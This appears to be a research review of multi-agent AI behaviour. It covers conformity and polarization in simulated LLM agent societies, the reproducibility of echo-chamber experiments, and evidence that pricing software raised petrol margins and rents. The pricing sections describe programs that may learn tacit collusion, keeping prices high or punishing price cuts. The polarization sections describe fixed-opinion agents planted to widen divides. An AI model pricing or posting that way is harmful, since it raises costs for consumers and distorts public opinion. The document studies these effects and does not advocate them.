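The content mattered most for agents with few contacts. If one of an agent's three contacts had shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other three posts. On a sparse network, the gun post reached 73% of the agents when only 1.6% had shared it at the start, while the reach of the other posts grew only gradually as the number of initial sharers increased. These results come from one small model and one prompt, which told the agent to maximise engagement. Studying agents with a memory or different personas would take many more measurements.

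### Stuck on an unwanted opinion

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used single-agent responses to work out when a group can settle on an opinion that its members would not otherwise choose. In their simulations, each of 50 agents saw a list of the opinions of the other 49 and named the one it wanted to support. The opinions came in 100 opposing pairs, which ranged from gun rights against gun control to cats against dogs. For almost all pairs and all nine models tested, the chance of choosing the first opinion closely followed

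P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, h is the model's bias towards the first, and β is the strength of conformity.

With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time when the group is evenly divided, but only 4% of the time when everyone else holds the second. A group that starts close to agreement on the second opinion will therefore stay there, with about 94% of its members holding it, even though they would usually choose the first in an evenly divided group. This can happen only if β is above 1 and the bias h is small enough (below 0.27 for β = 2).

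More than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues then started groups with 95% of agents on the unfavoured side, and the formula correctly separated the pairs where groups stayed on that side from those where they recovered. Gemma groups, for example, always returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, but could get stuck on either side of a question about gender and biological sex.

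"Misalignment" is a strong word for this result. It means that a group holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even split, so it would apply equally to a group that keeps preferring dogs when it would have settled on cats from an even split. The agents had no task, no arguments and no record of their own previous opinion, so the list of other agents' views was almost the only information they had. The experiment does not show whether a good argument would change the group's opinion.

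De Marzo and colleagues report that more advanced models follow the majority more closely, whereas in the song experiment such models followed it less. The lack of other evidence may also explain this difference, since a stronger model can make better use of lyrics but has nothing else to use when it sees only a list of opinions. Reasoning may contribute to the difference too, because De Marzo and colleagues switched it off or set it to the minimum.

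### How few agents can turn a group

A group that has agreed on a letter may still switch if some members refuse to go along. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this by adding agents that always used the other letter. The proportion needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. The lowest figure, from groups of 48 agents running Llama 3 70B, amounts to a single agent. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter even when no such agents were added.

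This range makes any general figure for a critical mass unreliable, including the 25% that Flint Ashery and colleagues cite from an experiment with people. A minority can be small if it pushes a group towards something the model already favours. Each group in these experiments ran on a single model. Preferred letters differed between models, so a mixed group might have no strong lean for a minority to exploit.

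De Marzo and colleagues tested whether a change in opinion outlasts the agents that caused it. They added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50 and later removed them. On the question about gender and biological sex, the original agents changed sides and did not change back. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. The newcomers made up 41% of the enlarged group in the first case, but De Marzo and colleagues report that fewer than 10% can be enough for some opinions. They also point out that agents respond to the opinions they see. A few accounts that post constantly could therefore have the influence of a much larger group.

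Group size has two opposing effects on whether a group stays stuck. Baumann and Starnini cite earlier experiments by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which models followed a majority less strongly as the group grew. If β falls below 1, a group can no longer get stuck on an opinion its members do not favour. But as long as β stays high, a larger group is less likely to escape by chance. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.2, the group recovers once support for the unfavoured opinion falls from 94% to about 71%. This takes about 11 agents switching at nearly the same time in a group of 50, and about 110 in a group of 500.

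A larger network can also contain agents with far more contacts. The best-connected agent in Baumann and Starnini's networks had 155 contacts. In a network of a million agents built by the same rule, the best-connected agent would typically have several thousand, and nobody has measured how an agent responds to that many.

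## Experiments: language models that form opposed camps

Agents that see what others chose often end up agreeing, but in some experiments language-model agents split into camps that hold opposite views and mostly hear their own side. Researchers disagree about when these splits happen, partly because a group can look divided by one measure and united by another.

### Measuring a divided group

Most of these studies place opinions on a scale from −2 (strongly against) to 2 (strongly in favour). Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Echo Chambers*, calculate three numbers from them:

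- Spread, which they call polarization, is the average squared distance between an agent's opinion and the group's mean.
- Disagreement is half the average squared gap between an agent and its neighbours (the agents it has links to), averaged over all agents.
- Neighbour correlation is the correlation between agents' opinions and the average opinions of their neighbours.

Suppose A, B and C are all linked to one another, as are D, E and F, and the only link between the two groups joins C and D.

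| Group | A, B, C | D, E, F | Spread | Disagreement | Neighbour correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | −1, 1, 0 | 0, −1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.94 | −1.00 |
| Two camps | −1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Two extreme camps | −2, −2, −2 | 2, 2, 2 | 4.00 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Consensus | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

When the mixed group turns into two camps, neighbours agree much more, while the population as a whole divides. None of the three numbers is enough on its own to identify camps. Disagreement is low in the two moderate camps but even lower in a consensus. Spread can be large without camps, and is 2 when opinions are distributed evenly over −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Disagreement quadruples when the camps become extreme, although every agent still has the same allies.

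### Three experiments with different results

Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, found that agents drifted towards consensus. Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, found two opposed camps, and Wang and colleagues found echo chambers. The experiments differed in almost everything that could matter:

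| | Chuang and colleagues | Piao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10 | Thousands | 50 |
| Network | None; any two agents could meet | Random at first, then the agents' own choice | Chosen by the researchers, in three shapes |
| Personas | Written by the researchers, with job, age and politics | None | Random age, gender and personality |
| Who hears whom | Random pairs | Contacts that agents choose | Only neighbours within 2 points of the agent's own opinion |
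| Topics | Claims with a known answer | Party allegiance, gun control, abortion | A contested question, such as euthanasia |

In Chuang and colleagues' experiment, one agent wrote a tweet at each of 100 steps, and another read it and gave its own view. Two agents started at each of the five opinions, so the standard deviation of opinions was initially 1.49. By the end, it had fallen to 0.60 for false claims and 0.66 for true ones, as agents moved towards the correct answer. Even when all ten agents began strongly convinced that global warming is a hoax, their average opinion went from 2 to −1.3.

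Agents that answered the same question repeatedly without interacting tended to shift their answers in the same direction. Much of the consensus therefore came from the model's training rather than from persuasion. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports a similar effect in some model families, where groups can end up with opinions outside the range they started with.

Chuang and colleagues then told the agents to believe only what supported their views and dismiss the rest. The standard deviation of their opinions started at 1.49 and ended at 1.24 for false claims and 1.52 for true ones. The instruction seems mostly to have preserved the original differences, though the researchers call the result fragmentation. The spread clearly grew only for true claims with a different memory format, where the standard deviation reached 1.65.

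Piao and colleagues gave each agent little more than a starting opinion. Each agent wrote reasons for its opinion, decided whether to contact an acquaintance or a stranger, and tried to persuade that agent. At first, 40% of agents were neutral. That share fell to 22.5% on party allegiance, 5.1% on banning abortion and 0.4% on gun control. The share of conversations between agents in the same camp grew to between 48.5% and 88.3%. When the researchers replaced the network the agents had chosen with a random or unchanging one, a single camp dominated.

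The left-leaning camp was initially larger. When two agents that already agreed talked, right-leaning agents sometimes switched sides, but left-leaning agents did not. Piao and colleagues then had the agents check what they wrote against their current opinion and rewrite anything inconsistent. The camps became roughly equal in size, which Piao and colleagues take as evidence that interaction, not the model's bias, produces the division. However, the check also makes agents less likely to change their minds, so it may help camps last. It cannot fully explain the camps, because they had formed without it.

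Wang and colleagues built more of the division into their design. Under their rule, an agent at 2 never hears from anyone below 0, and an agent at −2 never hears from anyone above 0. This is a bounded-confidence rule, except that a language model updates each agent's opinion instead of averaging. In one of their networks, the averaging version reduced the spread of opinions by 0.22 over the simulated month, while the language-model version increased it by 0.58.

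### Repeating the echo-chamber experiment

Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026), in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, rebuilt Wang and colleagues' experiment from separate parts that they could change one at a time. They used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and averaged five runs. In a small-world network, most links stay within tight groups but a few connect distant ones. In a scale-free network, a few agents have far more links than the rest. These are the changes from start to finish:

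| Network | Study | Spread | Disagreement | Neighbour correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | Wang and colleagues | +0.58 | −0.19 | +0.40 |
| Small-world | Sarangi and colleagues | +0.52 | +0.02 | +0.30 |
| Scale-free | Wang and colleagues | +0.58 | −0.47 | +0.67 |
| Scale-free | Sarangi and colleagues | +0.59 | −0.36 | +0.58 |
| Random | Wang and colleagues | +0.94 | +0.16 | +0.49 |
| Random | Sarangi and colleagues | +0.46 | +0.05 | +0.35 |

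The scale-free result held up well, but Wang and colleagues' conclusion that random networks resist echo chambers did not. They based it on the rise in disagreement, which tends to increase with the spread of opinions even when agents keep the same allies. Neighbour correlation rose more in their random network than in their small-world one. In the reproduction, the two networks gave nearly the same results on all three measures.

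Sarangi and colleagues next changed who heard whom in the scale-free network:

| Agents hear | Final spread | Final neighbour correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours with similar opinions | 2.72 | 0.38 |
| Random neighbours | 2.43 | 0.45 |
| Neighbours with opposing opinions | 1.80 | 0.41 |

The spread had started at 2.13 and the correlation at −0.20. With random neighbours, the spread still rose about half as much as under the similarity rule. Neighbours came to resemble one another under all three rules, so hearing any neighbours was enough to produce local agreement, without the similarity rule.

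The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the exposure rule. In a version where agents could post, repost, reply and like, the spread rose from 2.13 to 2.99. Each prompt reminded the agent of its previous opinion. Without the reminder, the final spread was 2.70, and agents changed their opinions by an average of 0.24 per step instead of 0.10. The original memory summarised each day and then added that summary to a long-term one. Replacing it with a simpler memory lowered the spread further, to 2.39. Together, these two changes removed about 70% of the increase.

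Changing the model changed the pattern. With the reminder and the original memory, agents running Qwen3.5-4B reached a spread of 2.61, but their neighbour correlation ended at −0.11. Their opinions moved apart without neighbours coming to agree, so on these measures the group was more polarized but had no echo chambers.

### Small choices, personalities and stubborn agents

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of sensitivity in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the prompt gave their persona as a descriptive bullet list than when it gave the same content as a paragraph. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the difference was about 1 point.

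In the echo-chamber test, 100 agents had fixed opinions on AI regulation and a fixed network, so a divide could appear only in whose posts they responded to. Agents directed 46% of their responses to their own side in the network least sorted by opinion, and 54% in two slightly more sorted networks. The share was 76% when supporters of regulation held the best-connected positions and 69% when opponents did. Showing agents ten posts instead of five raised the share from 54% to 57%. Memory length and how often agents were active made no significant difference.

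Ye and colleagues do not count the network effects as flaws, because real networks also differ in these ways. But the jump from 46% to 54% means that a small change to the starting links could determine whether a researcher reports mostly cross-party or mostly same-party conversation. Because opinions could not change, the test does not show whether such choices also affect how far apart opinions move.

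In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of 100 agents each and varied how much their personalities differed. Groups with varied personalities had a wider range of opinions but were less segregated into camps, whereas groups with similar personalities became echo chambers with one shared view. Making agents more open to experience increased polarization in disagreeable groups and reduced it in agreeable ones. Even a random mix of personalities, like the one Wang and colleagues used, can therefore affect the results. Bin Tareaf's platform also contributed to the camps by ranking posts partly by how close the author's opinion was to the reader's.

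A few agents that never change their opinions can greatly widen the spread of opinions in a network. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, placed up to six such agents, all very active and with extreme opinions, in networks taken from Twitter and Reddit. These agents widened the spread most when distributed across communities, where each pushed its neighbours further in the direction they already leaned. Extreme agents that could change their opinions had a much smaller effect, and the spread often drifted back towards its usual level.

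Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues also tried countermeasures, including neutral moderators, random posts from elsewhere in the network and filters on extreme posts. These reduced the damage but generally did not undo it. Moderators that always argued against their neighbours' majority view helped when manipulators were present, but could increase polarization when there were none.

### Whether the exposure rule creates the camps

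*Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (Ohagi, 2024) comes closest to a direct test, because it varies one number, α, in the rule for who hears whom. In each of ten turns, 100 agents each heard five others. The higher α was, the more an agent heard from those on its own side with more extreme views. If every opinion is equally common, an agent whose opinion is 1 hears opinions that average 0.57 when α is 0.5 and 1.05 when α is 1. Only the lower α therefore pulls this agent towards the middle.

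GPT-4 agents discussing whether AI should have human rights all ended up strongly against it at α = 0.5. At α = 1 they split between the two extremes, with most against. But when the question was whether master's graduates should take a doctorate or a job, GPT-4 agents split at both values, while GPT-3.5 agents converged at both. Ohagi reports that values of α close to 0, where agents hear all sides about equally, gave much the same results as 0.5. If this includes GPT-4 on the doctorate question, opposed camps can form with almost no bias in which opinions agents hear.

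The rule is thus enough to cause division in some experiments, but it is not necessary in all of them. Piao and colleagues have the best evidence that camps can emerge from interaction, because their agents chose their own contacts and the division disappeared when the researchers removed that choice. Gu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Driven Agents for Simulating Echo Chamber Formation*, also let language models change both the network and their opinions, and report clusters of like-minded agents. According to PPC Land's *social media platform interventions fail to address core structural problems researchers find*, partisan echo chambers formed even on a simulated platform with no recommendation algorithm, where agents could only post, repost and follow.

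Even when agents choose their own contacts, the cause of the camps remains unclear, because both sides of the gun control and abortion disputes appear throughout the text that models learn from. An agent that avoids its opponents may be reproducing what people do in that text. A better experiment would use an invented dispute and give every group the same agents and starting opinions. Some groups would hear random members, some would choose contacts with opinions visible, and some would choose with opinions hidden. Others would hear only similar agents, or answer repeatedly without any contact. If camps formed only when agents could see opinions and choose, a preference for like-minded contacts would be the likely cause. If they formed only when agents were restricted to similar contacts, that would suggest the experiment's design caused them, while camps that formed without contact would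 suggest the model did. Running each version with and without a reminder of the agent's own opinion would show how much of the division comes from agents repeating their earlier opinions.

Most of these agents imitate human users, with human ages, jobs or personalities. Piao and colleagues' agents had no personas, but some still wrote as committed party supporters. The agents also gain nothing from winning an argument, unlike Banisch and Olbrich's learners, whose reward was agreement. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how models portray human disagreement than about agents that pursue conflicting goals for different owners.

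There is little evidence on how group size affects the formation of camps. Chuang and colleagues found the same trends with 20 agents as with ten. Other studies used larger groups, but they also differed in topics, networks and prompts, so the effect of size can't be isolated. In principle, self-chosen camps should form more easily in a large group. If opinions are spread evenly over five positions, an agent in a group of ten shares its exact opinion with only one other agent. In a group of 1,000, it shares that opinion with 199 others and could fill its whole circle of contacts with them.

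## Observation: deployed pricing software and networks of agents

Firms rarely reveal which program sets their prices or how it works, so researchers have to infer both from the prices. German petrol stations offer unusually good data because, since August 2013, they have had to report every price change in real time to a public authority, which passes the prices on to websites, apps and car navigation systems. Pricing programs that learn from past prices and sales became widely available to these stations in 2017.

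Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied station prices across the country from January 2016 to December 2018. They had no list of stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how large its price changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. For each measure, they found the week of the sharpest change. They counted a station as an adopter if the weeks for at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

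Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a manager might buy the software when local conditions are already changing. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A head office that subsidises the software makes adoption more likely at all its stations, regardless of local conditions.

### When both stations adopt

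The margin is the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price, and it averaged about 8.3 cents a litre without the software. Assad and colleagues estimate that adoption changed it as follows:

| Stations in the postcode area | Change in margin (cents per litre) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | +0.3 | 0.5 |
| Several stations, effect on an adopter | +0.9 | 0.2 |
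| Two stations, one adopts | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two stations, both adopt | +3.2 | 1.2 |

When both stations adopted pricing software, the average margin rose by 38% and the pump price by about 3%. The standard error implies a range of roughly 10% to 66% for the rise in the margin, so its size is much less certain than its direction.

Assad and colleagues also compare stations with and without local rivals. If the software raised margins only by predicting demand or costs better, it should raise them at both kinds of station. But the estimated effects differ by 0.6 cents, with a standard error of about 0.5 on the difference, so the true effects could be equal. The contrast between markets with one adopter and those with two is stronger evidence that competition changed.

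In markets with two adopters, the estimated increase was 0.6 cents in the first six months, 1.2 in the next six and 3.9 after a year. Only the last figure is statistically significant at the 5% level. This pattern is consistent with programs gradually learning to keep prices high, but staff could also have spent that year adjusting the settings. Few markets had two adopters for long enough to show the later effect.

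When both stations had adopted pricing software, the chance that one responded to the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, but responses to price increases did not become more common. Response speed was one of the three habits used to identify adopters, which explains some of this change but not why only responses to cuts became more common. The station that usually charged more also seemed to stop undercutting its rival. In markets without adopters, it did so on about 10% of days. The estimated fall was 13 percentage points, which is more than that starting level, so the estimate is imprecise.

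The numbers changed between versions of the study. Hammond and colleagues cite the 2020 version, in which margins rose by 28% when both stations adopted. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two members of the team, describe a revised test that uses four signs of adoption, including how prices respond to crude oil costs and local weather. The revised test identified only about 20% of stations as adopters. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when all of them adopted. The published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, keeps the central result that margins in these small markets rise only if every station adopts.

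Assad and colleagues call their 2021 estimates lower bounds because the test probably missed some adopters, but missed adopters can also make this kind of estimate too large. Suppose a brand's support leads 60 of its 100 stations to adopt the software, which raises each adopter's margin by 1 cent. The brand's average margin rises by 0.6 cents. If the test detects only 30 adopters, dividing 0.6 by 0.3 gives an apparent gain of 2 cents each. If a brand also changed its general pricing policy when it introduced the software, the method would attribute both effects to the software.

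### Learning, speed or a shared supplier

Even if software caused the higher margins, the price records do not reveal how. The programs might have learned to collude, they might simply react faster than people, or a supplier might have coordinated its customers' prices. These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Only one of two sellers adopts | Both adopt, different suppliers | Both adopt, same supplier |
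|---|---|---|---|
| Learned collusion | Little change | Prices can rise after a delay | Prices can rise after a delay |
| Fast reaction | Prices rise | Prices can rise | Prices can rise |
| Supplier coordinates its customers | Little change | Little change | Prices rise |

The German data cannot distinguish between the last two columns because Assad and colleagues did not know which software each station used. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems.

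Pricing algorithms that react quickly to rivals' prices can lead to higher prices even without learning or punishing price cuts. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) tracked prices at the five largest online retailers of allergy medicines. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one did so daily, and two did so early every Sunday. Compared with the fastest retailer, the daily retailer charged 10% more for the same products, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

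The two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues can illustrate why a difference in speed matters. Suppose one seller fixes its price for a week, and the other responds within an hour with whatever price earns it the most. The slow seller gains little from a price cut because its rival responds quickly. Its best price is about 1.64, and the fast seller's best reply is about 1.55, both above the competitive price of 1.47. The slow seller earns 0.24 and the fast one 0.30, compared with 0.22 each if they set prices at the same time.

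In Brown and MacKay's model of the five retailers, such differences raise average prices by 5% and profits by 10% compared with a hypothetical market in which all five set prices simultaneously. The observed price gaps could partly reflect other differences between the retailers, such as customer loyalty.

Margins in the German study did not rise when only one station adopted the software, so a difference in speed does not explain the result. Two equally fast programs can also keep prices high by following fixed rules. Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, analyse two sellers whose programs react almost instantly but whose owners can replace them only occasionally. Suppose A's program always charges the low price from the earlier two-price example. B loses nothing by installing a program that copies A's price. When A next revises its program, its best choice is one that starts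 at the high price and then matches B, because B will follow. Each then earns 0.34 instead of 0.22. With standard forms of demand, the high price is the only equilibrium outcome in this two-price model.

Fixed rules can also produce high prices that help nobody. In 2011, two programs on Amazon priced a biology textbook at nearly $24 million. Brown and MacKay report that one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of repricing therefore raised prices by about 27%. At that rate, a $100 book would reach $24 million in about 52 rounds.

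Most of the Amazon sellers in Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* used software to undercut rivals. Sellers that began using repricing tools lowered their prices by 17%, and market prices fell by almost 10%. Software companies then offered "resetting" rules, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage rivals to raise theirs. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, these rules eventually raised market prices by 11.4%. The two estimates come from different comparisons, but if both effects applied to the same product, they would nearly cancel out (0.903 × 1.114 = 1.006). The resulting price cycles were rare, even among products with at least one seller that used repricing software.

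### Landlords with the same software

Rental software provides a better test of a shared supplier because researchers know which program many buildings used. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, followed apartment buildings in 50 US metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used pricing software. The two dominant programs, YieldStar and LRO, had separate owners until late 2017, when RealPage, which owned YieldStar, bought LRO from the Rainmaker Group.

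Some of the software's effect came from helping buildings respond to the market. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents and filled more apartments than similar buildings without it. During the recovery, they charged higher rents and left more apartments empty. But rents were higher and occupancy was lower in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same program, whereas better responses to demand alone should move rents and occupancy in the same direction as more buildings adopt. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect of this kind between buildings using one program and buildings using the other.

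Unseen differences in costs could produce the same pattern, so they also estimated a model of rental demand in ten cities. Rent is cost plus markup, and each theory of how landlords behave implies a different markup. For example, if a rent is $1,500, independent pricing might imply a markup of $300 and a cost of $1,200, while joint pricing might imply $325 and $1,175. Under the correct theory, the implied costs should not vary with factors that affect only markups. By this test, buildings with the same program seemed to maximise their joint profit before RealPage bought LRO, while buildings with different programs did not.

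The estimated effect of joint pricing is $25 a month per apartment. Calder-Wang and Kim apply it to 4.2 million apartments and report a total of about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month for that many apartments comes to $1.26 billion a year. In slides presented the same month, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) give $53 per apartment and describe the results as "not forensic evidence of collusion". The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) gave an estimate of $70, but it assumed without testing that the software coordinated prices.

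An article in PYMNTS, a business publication, draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol to explain why the $25 figure might be small. A nearly full building cannot take many tenants from a rival that raises its rent, so coordination adds little to the market power that landlords already have.

Pooling data may also change rents without collusion, because it gives each landlord better information for its own decisions. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) propose a way to identify rents that data sharing alone could not explain. Until such a test gives clear results, joint pricing remains the better-supported explanation but not the only possible one.

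Group size has a different effect here than in learned collusion. The German increases occurred in markets with two or three stations, where each program could follow every rival. If a supplier recommends prices that maximise its customers' joint profit, each new customer leaves tenants with fewer independent alternatives and makes higher rents more profitable. So the supplier could have more influence in a market with a hundred landlords than in one with two, if enough of them follow its recommendations.

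### What counts as an agreement

Under competition law, collusion requires an agreement between firms, and high prices alone are generally legal. Clark and Ershov explain that authorities look for communication between competitors because they can rarely prove collusion from prices alone. If two firms separately install learning programs and never communicate, their conduct would not violate the law in most jurisdictions, even if the programs learn to punish price cuts. Lamba and Zhuk quote Harrington, who reaches a similar conclusion about US law for software that chooses its pricing rules without human intervention.

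Authorities have more to investigate when competitors share a supplier, because the supplier's contracts and data connect them. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging a scheme to reduce competition among landlords, and settled in November 2025. Sethi (2026) recounts in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that a RealPage executive, asked about the software's role in a 14.5% rent increase in Nashville, replied, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." The remark is evidence about the software's effect on rents, but it does not establish that landlords agreed to raise them.

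According to Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure*, the proposed settlement would require RealPage to stop using competitors' nonpublic data to calculate rents and to retrain its models on permitted data. The terms would last seven years but could end after four. They would not prevent software from learning independently from public prices, which is all that the simulated sellers and language models in earlier experiments needed.

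McQuade (2025) argues that existing antitrust law does not adequately cover arrangements like RealPage's, and that new laws should target their critical features. New York and California became the first states to ban the use of pricing software to determine rents, according to a February 2026 update to Shelterforce's *Legislators Push Back Against Rent Setting Software* (2025). Seattle's law fines landlords $7,500 each time they use such a service. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) reports a new wave of lawsuits under municipal rules, which may make liability easier to prove than antitrust law does. Banning the software avoids the need to prove an agreement, but it could remove the lower rents that Calder-Wang and Kim observed during the recession.

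Changing the definition of an agreement would not cover every cause of high prices. MacKay (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, treats the harm from fast-reacting programs as separate from collusion, because each firm can raise its profit without coordinating. Clark and Ershov suggest testing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and flagging those that punish price cuts. Such tests would miss Brown and MacKay's fast retailers and learning programs that keep prices high only because they have stopped trying lower ones.

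### Agents on networks and trading floors

Researchers can compare thousands of petrol markets, but they can usually observe only one history of a social network. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in 2026, a post might become popular because agents copy one another, because of its quality or because of its position on the page. Unlike Hashemi and colleagues in their song experiment, an observer cannot rerun the network or hide its popularity counts.

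The number of accounts is also a poor measure of how many agents make their own decisions. One person can run several agents and tell each what to post, so two opposed camps of agents might reflect two groups of owners. To measure copying among the agents themselves, researchers would need to know who controls each account, what instructions it received and which posts it saw before it acted.

Lee and colleagues set four conditions for a society of AI agents: each agent pursues its own or its user's goals, the group has common rules, agents make their own decisions, and a large population keeps interacting. They argue that no existing system fully meets these conditions. Trading programs on financial exchanges come close, but they carry out strategies that people designed, so Lee and colleagues describe them as a society of the firms that run them.

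This makes correlated trading difficult to interpret. Many programs selling at the same time may be copying one another, using similar models or reacting independently to the same news. The Federal Reserve and European Central Bank working papers by Hansen and Lee and by Anand and colleagues do not establish which explanation is right, because both report experiments. The experiments show how similar models might behave in a market, which can justify a warning, but neither paper documents a real market event that AI systems caused by trading alike.

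Better records would help investigators work out why programs sold together. In a September 2026 memo, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, the Cooperative AI Foundation proposes standard identifiers for agents, registries of models, continuous monitoring and incident reports. With identifiers and registries, an investigator could check whether the programs ran on the same model. To tell whether they copied one another or reacted to the same news, the investigator would also need a record of what each program had seen.

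Even these records might not reveal envy, because undercutting a rival is also ordinary competition. Selling below cost would be stronger evidence of envy, but the seller might be clearing old stock or trying to drive the rival out and raise prices later. An investigator would need to know the seller's costs and the program's objective to rule out such motives.
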